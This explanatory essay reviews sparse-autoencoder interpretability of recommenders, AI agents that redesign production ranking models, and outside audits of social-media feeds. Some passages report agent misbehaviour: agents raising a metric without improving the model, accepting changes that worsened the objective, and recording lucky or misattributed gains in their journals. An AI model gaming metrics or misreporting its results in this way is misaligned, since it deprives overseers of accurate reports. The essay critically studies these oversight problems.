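In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) studied GPTRec and BERT4Rec, two transformers that read the films or songs a person has chosen and predict the next one. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the 64 numbers at one layer as 2,048 units, with about 100 active at a time. For each genre, they then looked for the unit whose activation correlated best with it. For GPTRec and the MovieLens-20M film ratings, these correlations averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the model's original numbers. The correlation was 0.71 for horror and 0.29 for crime. Some units matched things that no genre label covers, such as the Star Wars series. But on music data, one of the original numbers matched pop better than any unit did, apparently because pop is so broad that each unit captured only part of it.

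Arviv and colleagues used far fewer units (22 for films and 70 for musicians) to interpret a matrix factorisation model and a small neural recommender. They had GPT-4.5 name each unit based on the items that activated it most. In the matrix factorisation model, all of the top 50 films for the "comedy" unit were comedies. In the neural model, only 24 of the top 50 films for the "crime" unit were labelled as crime, although Arviv and colleagues think some of the others should have been.

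The names given to units also depend on the labels available. Spišák and colleagues trained 8,192 units and named them using tags that people had given films in the MovieLens-25M data. One unit best matched "hannibal lecter", "fbi" and "anthony hopkins", which makes sense. Another best matched "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi". The first Star Wars film has all three of these tags, and more tags overall than any other film, so the data could hardly separate the three.

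A name that fits a unit's strongest cases may still fail on new ones. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four recommenders and four public datasets, with 1,024 units for each combination. A language model named each unit from five cases that strongly activated it. Using only that name, the model then sorted ten new cases into five that activated the unit and five that didn't. A name passed if the model sorted at least eight cases correctly. For the transformer SASRec and Amazon grocery reviews, 157 of 1,004 distinct names passed. Across all the combinations, between 9% and 23% passed.

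Tossing a coin for each case would pass about 5% of units, so a few of those successes may be luck. But the language model was small, and a better one might have found better names. Human experts rated the names 3.89 out of 4 for relevance on average, but they saw only names that had already passed.

Nobody knows the true mix of interests behind a real user's purchases, so Kozaczuk and colleagues invented 75 kinds of shopper, such as dog lovers and new parents. They had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 simulated people, each a mixture of two to six kinds, then trained a recommender on the histories and a sparse autoencoder on the recommender's embeddings. The autoencoder found directions close to 73 of the 75 kinds. It was worse at estimating each person's mixture. Its estimates scored 0.58 for agreement with the true mixtures, where 1 is perfect and the best possible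 linear method scored 0.78.

That is probably the best evidence that the method can find real structure. It also partly answers a criticism from research on language models, where autoencoders with frozen random directions sometimes did as well as trained ones. In tests on simpler embeddings, Kozaczuk and colleagues found that a similar baseline did as well only when the autoencoder had many times more units than the embedding had numbers. But they built their shoppers as mixtures of a few separate kinds, as the theory assumes, and real people may not divide up so neatly.

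### What happens when someone turns a unit up?

Klenitskiy and colleagues raised the science fiction unit to 5, above its value in nearly all real cases, for a user whose recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. Every film on the new list was science fiction, and many were still action films or thrillers. Across users, changes of less than 2 in either direction mostly reduced accuracy by under 10%, and large changes reduced it much more.

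Steering the same model with an ordinary classifier trained on genre labels worked about as well overall as steering it with a sparse autoencoder. An engineer who already knows which property to look for may therefore not need a sparse autoencoder. Its advantage is that it can find properties nobody thought to label.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) studied how the recommender SASRec represents popularity. They gave it invented users who had chosen only hits and others who had chosen only obscure items, and compared how each of 4,096 units responded to the two groups. They then turned down the units that responded more to the hits and turned up the others. On the MovieLens-1M data, this reduced a measure of how unequally films were recommended from 0.749 to 0.668 (0 would mean all films appeared equally often), while accuracy fell by about 5%. Random noise that reduced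 accuracy by a similar amount left inequality at 0.739. Adjusting all 4,096 units had the largest effect, so the model doesn't seem to represent popularity in just one or two units.

A follow-up, *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026), used a harder comparison, adjusting randomly chosen units by the same amount. Adjusting the identified units worked clearly better on films and beer. On Yelp restaurant reviews the difference was small, and at one setting adjusting the random units worked slightly better.

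Steering also depends on the recommender. Spišák and colleagues steered ELSA, a model that compares embeddings by their angle. When they raised the activation of a "love story" unit for a fan of classic Hollywood, *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music* moved up the recommendations along with *Titanic*. With another model, MultVAE, the same method of choosing units failed completely because many tags led to the same few units. A different method helped, but the results were still worse than ELSA's.

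The weakest effect comes from fashion. Alfasi and colleagues trained 50 units on a matrix factorisation model of Amazon Fashion, and Claude Opus 4.5 named them. Six corresponded to women's clothing. In a sample of 50 users, multiplying the six units' activations by 1.5 raised women's products from 53% to 54% of recommendations, and halving the activations lowered the share to 52%. They call this a controllable axis. The share moves in the expected direction, but so little that these units can explain very little of why women's products make up about half of recommendations.

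Steering need not serve the user. Arviv and colleagues propose using it to promote an item to a chosen audience. They raised the value of one unit in Bob Dylan's embedding until he reached the top 30 for fans of metal and electronic music who had shown no interest in him.

### What the reconstruction loses

The units describe x̂ rather than x, so if the two differ in ways that matter, a good description of the units may not describe the recommender well. Researchers check this by replacing x with x̂ and measuring the recommender's accuracy again, often with nDCG, which is higher when the right items are ranked nearer the top.

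| Study | Recommender and data | Units | nDCG with reconstructed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | GPTRec, films | 2,048 | 0.098, down from 0.100 |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) | SASRec, films | 2,048 to 8,192 | 0.1202, down from 0.1204 |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) | SASRec, restaurants | 2,048 to 8,192 | 0.0197, down from 0.0202 |
| Spišák and colleagues | ELSA, films | 2,048 to 8,192 | 94% of the original with 32 active units, 87% with 8 |

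These losses are small, but the better reconstructions use many active units. Klenitskiy and colleagues needed about 100 per prediction to keep the loss to 2%, which is too many for anyone to take in as a reason. When they cut the average to about nine, accuracy fell by 13%. Spišák and colleagues did better by training the autoencoder to match the embedding's angle. This kept 97% of ELSA's accuracy with 32 active units, but made the results much worse for MultVAE.

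Arviv and colleagues found that when they trained an autoencoder only to reproduce a recommender's embeddings, the recommendations from the reconstructed embeddings agreed poorly with the original top-30 lists. They therefore added a loss term penalising errors in the recommender's predictions. Giving that term more weight improved the agreement, but beyond a certain point it made the autoencoder's units harder to interpret.

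Average accuracy can also hide changes to individual lists. Alfasi and colleagues compared two kinds of autoencoder with almost identical accuracy and found that their top-ten lists shared only 87.5% of their items. Someone who asks why a particular item appeared might therefore get an explanation based on a reconstruction that would not have recommended it.

### From film ratings to a live feed

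These recommenders are tiny compared with the ones platforms use. MovieLens-1M has about 6,000 users and 3,400 films. Spišák and colleagues' largest dataset has 571,000 listeners and 41,000 songs. Alfasi and colleagues started with about a million shoppers but represented each with only 20 numbers. Kuaishou has hundreds of times as many users as the largest of these datasets, and Meta's HSTU is far bigger than any of these models. Size alone may not prevent interpretation, since researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on very large language models.

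The models studied can also differ from a production ranker in what they do, which is a more awkward problem. Most of the studies use models that take a list of a person's past choices and predict what else they would choose. *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking* (2026) describes a production ranker whose inputs also include running counts and other models' predictions, and which predicts watch time, likes, shares and taps to open a video in full screen. If a unit in that ranker turned out to represent another model's prediction of a long watch, an engineer would then have to interpret the other model too. Researchers did not try to explain a predicted chance of a comment, such as the 0.03 that put post B first, in any of the steering experiments.

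Films are also unusually easy to label because they have titles, genres and decades of reviews, and most are discussed in the text used to train language models. A clip posted an hour ago may have none of this information.

Retraining is another problem, and Meta can do it hourly on Explore. Ahmadov and Mansoury needed about 43 minutes to train their method on MovieLens-1M alone. A platform could presumably start from the previous autoencoder, but it would still have to check that the names given to its units still fit. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders that behave alike need not have learned the same features. After retraining, a unit named for horror might have split into two or become part of a broader one.

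As of December 2026, no large platform seems to have published research that applies a sparse autoencoder to its live ranking model, though a company could be using one privately. Kozaczuk and colleagues work at Amazon, but they tested their method on invented shoppers and public data.

Recombee, a Prague company that sells recommendation software, has come closer by making the recommender's own embeddings easier to interpret. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) modified a production-grade version of ELSA so that its embeddings have few non-zero numbers. The embeddings became up to ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy, and the non-zero numbers sorted items into groups that people could interpret. *SAERec* (2026) and *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026) also build readable features into the recommender. This approach seems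 more promising for a feed that keeps changing, because the recommender uses the readable numbers directly, so there is no separate reconstruction that has to stay faithful to it. But ELSA handles retrieval, the first stage of recommendation, and making that stage readable does not make the ranking model easier to interpret.

Readable embeddings would also expose private facts about users. Kozaczuk and colleagues applied their method to the purchases of about 5,000 Americans and used the named units to look for new parents and people who had moved house. Those they picked out were on average 5.3 times as likely as a random user to have reported the event. Anyone holding the embeddings and some example histories could do the same for more sensitive traits. The company could also use the names to find and delete such a unit, which it can't easily do while the trait is spread across unnamed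 numbers.

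## What do humans still understand when AI agents redesign the recommender?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to describe what an existing recommender has learned. In 2026, Google, Meta, Kuaishou, Alibaba and the Chinese games company NetEase published accounts of AI agents that change the recommender itself. These agents are language models with tools that let them edit code, start training jobs, read the results and choose what to try next. Engineers used to do all of this work, and they probably learned much of what they knew about their recommenders from it.

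### YouTube's two agents

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which two agents, both run on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, redesign the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The agents share an "experiment journal" that lists every configuration tried so far, its score on logged data and any results from live tests.

The offline agent proposes changes, starting from a research idea given by an engineer. It works in one of three roles. In the first, it changes the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training. In the second, it changes the architecture, which is how the model's calculations fit together. In the third, it changes the reward, a number calculated from users' behaviour and used in training as the measure of a good recommendation.

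Each proposal has an "explanation" of what the change is and why it might help, and a "delta", which is the edit itself. A typical edit affects about ten lines in a file of about a thousand. The software trains the changed model on logged data and gives it a score. For changes to the optimiser or architecture, the score is the model's prediction error. That wouldn't work for changes to the reward, because a model that only has to predict clicks will make smaller errors than one that also has to predict satisfaction, which is harder. Those changes get a different score, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people watched for a long time.

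Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates in the journal by their offline scores and any live results. It starts A/B tests of the top few, ends tests of candidates that have dropped down the list, and adds the new results to the journal for both agents to use. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers only have to supply the idea at the start and review the metrics at the end.

### A new factor in the reward

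Wang and colleagues published one of the agent's changes to the reward, with most of the names removed. In simplified notation, the old and new versions are:

old reward = (A + B) × C

new reward = N × (A + B) × C

N = max(floor, 1 − max(0, s) ÷ k)

The paper doesn't reveal what A, B and C measure, and it blanks out the three quantities labelled here floor, s and k. Suppose s is the number of minutes since the user last touched the screen, k is 10 and the floor is 0.2. If the old reward for a video was 5 and s is 4, N is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 and the new reward is 3. If s is 20, the subtraction gives −1, so the floor of 0.2 applies and the reward is 1. If s is zero or missing, the reward stays at 5.

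Assuming k is positive and the floor is below 1, a reader can tell that the new factor can only lower the reward, and that it lowers every part of the old formula by the same proportion. Wang and colleagues say the new signal shows whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Since a larger s means a smaller reward, s may well measure some kind of inactivity. But a reader can't tell whether the change mainly affects videos left playing after someone falls asleep or music someone plays while cooking.

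An engineer at YouTube can see the missing names, and the change is only a few lines long, so people inside the company can still read the objective. On the older feeds, somebody had chosen what to reward and could be asked why. But here an agent wrote part of the objective and the company launched it after the metrics improved, so nobody needed an opinion beforehand on whether YouTube should reward active engagement.

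The agent's changes to the architecture are easy to read for a different reason. In one, the published code clearly shows that the model computes 32 numbers and multiplies each by a "gate" between 0 and 1. But training determines what closes each gate, so someone can understand the edit completely and still know no more about what the model has learned.

### Small gains from many experiments

The table shows most of the launches on the watch page. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

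| Change | Main metric for all of YouTube | Main metric for the watch page |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Gated architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined gates | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward factor | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

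These gains are tiny, as are most gains on a system that engineers have refined for years. On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of the launches that people had produced by the usual methods in the previous six months, judged by the metric for all of YouTube, and 73% judged by the metric for the page.

The agents also run far more experiments, about 100 a week compared with 1 to 10 for engineers. An experiment used to take an engineer one to ten hours. Wang and colleagues put an engineer's time at zero when the agents run the experiment, but this can't include the work of building the system or reviewing its results. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

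The last row of the table involved four numerical settings in the reward. Engineers had searched for several months without finding values that improved both metrics. The agents found some in two weeks, using only the results of live tests. A/B tests already let people launch changes they couldn't explain, and agents let them do it much more often.

### Other companies' agents

Google has a second system, for retrieval. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agents completed 41 training runs in about two days and improved offline ranking quality by 19.9%. In a live test, the resulting model raised user satisfaction by 3.77%. The largest single gain came from giving videos more weight in training the longer people had watched them, although the paper describes the work as a search for better architectures. In the refined version, a video watched for 16 minutes counts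 four times as much as one watched for one minute. Anyone can understand that rule, but a team that thought it was only approving a new architecture could overlook that the rule also changes what retrieval favours.

In a separate session, the agents raised a metric without making the model any better. A person noticed, and the team reversed the change.

In March 2026 Meta announced its Ranking Engineer Agent, which works on the models that rank advertisements. The agent proposes a plan and estimates how much computing it will need, and an engineer approves both. It can then work for days or weeks, shutting down during training jobs and resuming when they finish. If something fails, it may adjust the plan within set limits. In its first use, three engineers proposed improvements to eight models. Meta had previously needed two engineers for each model, so each model could now get less than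 half of one engineer's attention.

In *EvoRec*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) go further and aim for "human-free operation". Their system at Alibaba runs up to 50 rounds of changes, and every five rounds an agent turns the results into general rules for later rounds. In a seven-day live test on a shopping platform in South-East Asia, the final model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%.

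Several larger deployments followed. *AgentX* (2026) covers Kuaishou's main feed and its local services. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) covers later work on the company's prediction models. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covers NetEase's app for gaming communities. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) covers a Meta model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar.

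| Account | What the agents tried | Live results | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentX* | 374 ideas in three weeks | 10 changes fit to launch; +0.561% app time on the main feed | Which ideas to build |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,586 completed evaluations over several months | Nine launch reviews with positive results | Which changes to test live and which to launch |
| Yang and colleagues | 636 experiments in about 25 days | Gains in five recent tests, including +0.3–0.8% watch time in one | Goals, limits and launches |
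| Li and colleagues | 1,097 changes in 31 days | +0.23% searches, give or take 0.15 points | The objective, the direction of the search and the final review |

In all four, people still decide what reaches users, but they see much less of the work than an engineer who had run the experiments would have.

### What engineers may stop learning

Some of the knowledge that agents now collect is practical. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what someone needs to know to run a single experiment on a big recommender at Meta: which of many files to edit, which hardware keeps failing, which software versions work together, and which saved copy of the model is current. A researcher learns this over several weeks. The system writes it into a "playbook" after one or two supervised rounds, and the hands-on time for an idea falls from hours or days to minutes. In autonomous mode, the system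 also skips the usual human checks, including code review. The paper recommends this mode only for low-risk ideas, once the playbook is mature.

The weeks of work that teach engineers details such as software versions, which few will miss having to remember, may also teach them to tell when a result looks wrong. That skill is harder to write in a playbook. On Meta's search suggestions, the agents' first objective gave too much credit for easy predictions, such as a user going straight to a page she obviously wanted. Engineers worked out why the apparent gains weren't carrying over to live use and replaced the objective. They also stepped in when the agents had failed eight times in a row at tuning the optimiser. Li and colleagues conclude that supervising agents requires "deeper domain expertise, not less".

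If that is right, companies may be relying on expertise that they have stopped renewing. Today's supervisors learned by running experiments themselves, but someone who joins the team next year may only ever see summaries of experiments.

People's ideas also still seem useful. At Kuaishou, 5.1% of engineers' ideas led to a launch, against 2.7% of the agents' ideas, although the agents tried so many more that they produced considerably more launches overall. Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRSE*, tested agents on six recommendation tasks and found that the agents did 13.35% better with ideas from human experts or recent research than with only their own.

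The number of changes alone makes it hard to review each one. The agents working on Meta's search suggestions accepted 325 changes in a month. Spending fifteen minutes on each would take an engineer about 81 hours, so, understandably, an engineer reviewed the accumulated result instead. Some of the changes in the final model had made the objective worse. The new model also took longer to show its suggestions, a delay that the agents' objective didn't include.

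### What a journal can preserve

This worry can make the way people worked before AI agents sound better than it was. Facebook's staff lost the tool that showed how a post got its rank, and Kuaishou's older pipeline had become a confusing mix of patches. Human teams often leave little record of failed experiments beyond what someone remembers.

The agents' records are much fuller. For each round, including failed ones, EvoRec stores the reason for the edit, the edit itself, a summary of the training log, the metrics and a verdict. Its general rules include references to the experiments that support them. The system used on Meta's search suggestions saves each accepted change separately, so an engineer can rebuild the model step by step from the original and trace any reported figure to the training run that produced it.

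YouTube's short edits help in the same way, though they were meant to reduce errors. When the agent had to write out the whole configuration file, it tended to leave out settings or make syntax errors. Asking only for the changed lines reduced these mistakes and also gave people something they could read in a minute.

Most of the edits are also familiar. The agents that Tian and colleagues tested improved on the original recommenders by 16.1% on average, mainly by tuning settings, adjusting the training and combining several models. They rarely invented a new algorithm. An engineer should be able to follow any one of these steps, but would find it much harder to follow several hundred of them together.

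Agents can add to what a team knows by testing an explanation and rejecting it. In one case at Kuaishou, a new model ranked items better, but people conducting a business review found that it predicted too many user actions overall. The agents first hypothesised that training gave too little weight to a built-in correction. They made that weight ten times larger, but the correction hardly changed. They dropped the idea and calculated a correction directly from the training data, which reduced the remaining error by about 23%. Yang and colleagues could report both the failed hypothesis and the remedy because the system had recorded them.

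### When the written reason is wrong

An agent writes its reason for a change in the journal before testing it. If the metric then rises, the gain is recorded beside the reason, and a reader will naturally assume that the reason explains the gain.

*AgentX* describes a case in which a model's accuracy rose slightly even though the gate an agent had added did nothing useful. The agent copied the design from a research paper. It multiplies each internal number x in the model by a gate, tanh(Vx), where V is a table of learned weights. The weights in V started so close to zero that the gate was almost zero too, and an x of 2 came out as roughly 0. This also blocked the training that might have corrected the gate. The model's AUC, a measure of how often it scores an item the user acted on above one she didn't, still rose by 0.0003.

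Kuaishou's system requires an agent to state in advance what the training logs should show if its reason for a change is correct. The logs showed that the gate was inactive, so the system didn't record the gain. Without this requirement, it would have recorded the gain in the journal as a success for the gate. The agent then changed the formula to x × (1 + tanh(Vx)), which leaves x almost unchanged when the gate is near zero. This time the logs matched the prediction, and AUC rose by 0.0022.

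Even that result may be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly and found that AUC varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002. If results in the earlier experiments varied about as much, a gain of 0.0022 from one run is encouraging but not conclusive.

Another example from Kuaishou shows how hard it is to assign credit when several things change at once. The agents tried ranking videos higher if people were likely to share, save or replay them. Watch time rose by only 0.021%, which could have been chance. The agents decided that the signal was too noisy, so they ignored weak signals, varied the weight by how active the user was, and replaced the underlying score with one aimed at watch time. Watch time then rose by 0.071%. *AgentX* treats this as evidence that all three changes made the signal more reliable, but the new score alone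 might have produced the whole improvement. Yang and colleagues are more careful in the later paper, pointing out that a gain from A and B together doesn't measure the effect of B.

Mistakes of this kind can also build on each other. At NetEase, a change that beat the current model by a set margin in a single run could become part of the baseline for later changes. Suppose agents try 100 changes that do nothing, and five beat the margin by luck. The journal will list five improvements, each with a plausible reason, and the recorded score will only have gone up. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". Their software had an optional safeguard that accounted for variation between runs, but it was switched off in the configuration they examined.

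NetEase's archive is also incomplete, because it doesn't fully link the changes that agents tested offline to the versions that engineers later tested on users. Someone trying to find out why the live feed changed might find thousands of entries and be unable to tell which one explains it.

### Missing evidence about engineers

The companies describe their experiments, hours and gains in detail, but say much less about what their engineers know. Wang and colleagues report how much time YouTube's engineers saved, but didn't test how well the engineers understand the resulting models. Li and colleagues' remark about deeper expertise is an opinion based on experience, and they didn't measure that expertise either.

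Engineers' understanding wouldn't be very hard to measure. A company could show engineers an untested change, ask them to predict its effect on several metrics, and compare those who supervise agents with those who still run their own experiments. It could also give both groups a faulty model and time how long each takes to find the fault without agents. Repeating both tests a year later would show whether the supervisors were getting worse at them.

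The same trial could test the journals. Some engineers would read several months of entries before making their predictions, and others would not. If those who read the entries predicted no better than the others, the agents' written reasons would be a poor replacement for what people used to learn by making the changes themselves.

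## What can outside researchers find out without opening the model?

Outside researchers can record what a feed shows to different people, and sometimes they can change what it shows and measure how people respond. These studies are called audits, and each method suits different levels of understanding. Outside researchers can't read an agent's journal or rerun a platform's live model.

| Method | What researchers do | Level it mainly reaches |
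|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Run automated accounts with chosen histories and record what the feed recommends | The learned model, through its outputs |
| Donated data | Collect, with permission, the posts that real users' feeds show them | The learned model's outputs for real people; with a survey, immediate effects |
| Feed settings | Pay users to switch between feeds that the platform offers | The effects of the whole ranking |
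| Browser extensions | Reorder, add or remove posts in users' feeds | The effects of particular kinds of post |
| Experiments with a platform | Have the company change the feed for some users | The effects of the ranking, or of one part of it |

None of these methods shows the code or can establish why one post came first. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues point out in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) that outside auditors lack the candidate sets, which include posts the recommender evaluated but didn't show. If a user's feed contains no gardening posts, an auditor can't tell whether the model ranked them too low to appear or the user's friends never wrote any.

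### Test accounts and the user's own choices

Researchers can use software to operate test accounts, deciding everything each account watches and clicks on. They can run accounts that differ in one respect and compare their feeds. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that used 120 such accounts on X during the 2024 US election. Right-leaning authors gained the most from X's recommendations to people who didn't follow them.

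A test account can't show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations. In studies with test accounts on YouTube, blindly following the recommendations led to ideologically biased videos. In studies of real browsing, people did not, on average, watch more radical videos over time. Both findings could be right, because neither kind of study compared what a person watched with what the same person would otherwise have watched.

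Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way to make that comparison. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans, 93 of them from the small group whose news viewing was mostly far-right. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule: the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the home page. The researchers gave each video a score for how partisan its channel was and calculated:

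user's preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

Suppose the next 60 videos a person watches have an average score of 0.20, and the top sidebar videos average 0.12. The preference is 0.08, which means she chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have picked for her. A negative figure would mean YouTube was recommending more partisan videos than she chose herself.

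The figure was positive under all three rules, though small for centrists and larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. YouTube's recommendations were therefore milder, on average, than what the heaviest viewers chose.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the home page, especially after the longer history. The researchers therefore found out something about the learned model, at least how quickly new behaviour outweighs old, without seeing its parameters.

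The method doesn't fully separate the two influences. People in the study chose their videos while YouTube was making recommendations to them, so their preferences may partly come from earlier recommendations. Bots also have no beliefs, so the method can't measure whether recommendations change what people believe. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the years since 2019, when YouTube substantially changed its recommender, so their results don't show whether earlier complaints about radicalisation were justified.

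### Feeds that users donate

In February 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two lists controls for whom each user followed.

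The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets normally vary). On a bell curve, a rise of that size would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile for anger. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24, and made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17.

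Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06) but liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest-first ones (by 0.18). Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new list was less angry and less hostile, but hostility fell almost entirely because the list left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

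The study recorded each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It measured how people reacted to each tweet, but not whether their opinions changed.

Milli and colleagues published their data, which let Efstratiou and colleagues investigate why right-leaning accounts did better in the ranked feed. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of them saw each account. The *New York Times* appeared to 56 people in the newest-first feed and 23 in the ranked one, while Elon Musk's account appeared to 94 and 179 respectively.

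Right-leaning accounts tended to gain exposure, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for how often an account stirred up conflict, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Left-leaning accounts still lost some exposure. Subscribers to Twitter Blue did no better than unverified accounts, even though the code Twitter published a month later contained a multiplier for their posts. The multiplier may have had little effect, or may not yet have been in use.

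The political difference was real, but a rule about politics may not have caused it. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice the 48 expected by chance, so a ranking that favoured accounts close to him would also favour the right. These are correlations, and all the factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation between accounts.

### The 2020 election experiments

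Researchers need something like a company's A/B test to find out whether a feed changes opinions. The best-known attempt was a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In one experiment, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a newest-first feed instead of the usual ranking (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

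These users spent less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. Over about three months, the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

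Other experiments in the project removed reshares or showed people less content from like-minded sources. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes one that removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation either.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta asked the journal *Science* to add a question mark to its presentation of the research, to imply that the question wasn't settled. *Science* replied that it considered the presentation fair.

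In 2024 Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors found a problem with the comparison feed, which Meta had changed during the experiment. According to a summary by University College Dublin, which Grabowicz had recently joined, Meta began making 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy news less visible. These "break glass" changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. They were temporary, and in March 2021 the feed went back to promoting a larger share of untrustworthy news.

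If a platform temporarily changes a feed during a study, the results may not apply at other times. In an invented example, untrustworthy sources normally supply 5% of the news people see in the ranked feed and 4.5% in the newest-first feed. Emergency changes then cut the ranked feed's figure by 24%, to 3.8%, without affecting the other feed. A study during those weeks would correctly find that the newest-first feed had a larger share of news from untrustworthy sources, although in an ordinary month it has a slightly smaller one.

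The random assignment is still valid despite the critique, so the differences between the groups were real effects of using one feed instead of the other at that time. The critique also bears more directly on what people saw than on whether their opinions changed. But most readers wanted to know about the ranking Facebook normally runs, and for part of the experiment Facebook was running a different one.

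Facebook apparently had a good reason for the ranking changes, and the academics were working with the company, but outsiders still couldn't be sure what the experiment had measured. Anyone who studies a feed from outside depends on a system that its owner can change at any time. A dated list of the ranking changes, published with the results, would at least have let readers judge how much they mattered.

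### Switching the ranking on

The 2020 experiment with newest-first feeds can show how the ranking had affected people's opinions only if removing the ranking reverses its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption without X's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first one. The researchers paid people to use one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

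Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, 25.2% of those told to switch to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those told to stay. On a combined measure of views about policy and current events, the switchers moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the newest-first one had no detectable effect on any of these views. Affective polarisation didn't change in either direction.

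One possible explanation is the accounts that people followed. The ranked feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists than the newest-first feed, and less than half as many by news organisations. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. People keep following such accounts after the ranking is turned off, so the switchers' newest-first feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who stayed.

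Turning off Facebook's ranking in 2020 may therefore have left much of the ranking's influence in place. The same problem affects Milli and colleagues' comparison, because Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom their participants followed. Twitter's own 2021 study largely avoided this problem because its control group had never moved to the personalised timeline.

The evidence for the effect of switching the algorithm on comes from only 1,206 people, who had chosen the newest-first feed and may differ from other users in ways the survey missed. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change. Gauthier and colleagues also relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had.

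### Reordering a feed in the browser

Researchers can test which posts matter by using a browser extension to change the feed before the user sees it, without the platform's agreement. Turning a whole ranking on or off doesn't show this. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains the technique. The extension intercepts the data that the platform's website sends to the browser, and can then move posts, insert new ones, rewrite text or change like counts.

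Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran an experiment with 1,256 Americans on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a browser extension that could alter their feeds. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and classed a post as divisive if it expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension pushed divisive posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. Others saw extra divisive posts for a week, taken from other participants' feeds.

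Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer divisive posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. People also felt less angry and sad while reading the feed with fewer divisive posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants didn't notice the extension affecting their experience.

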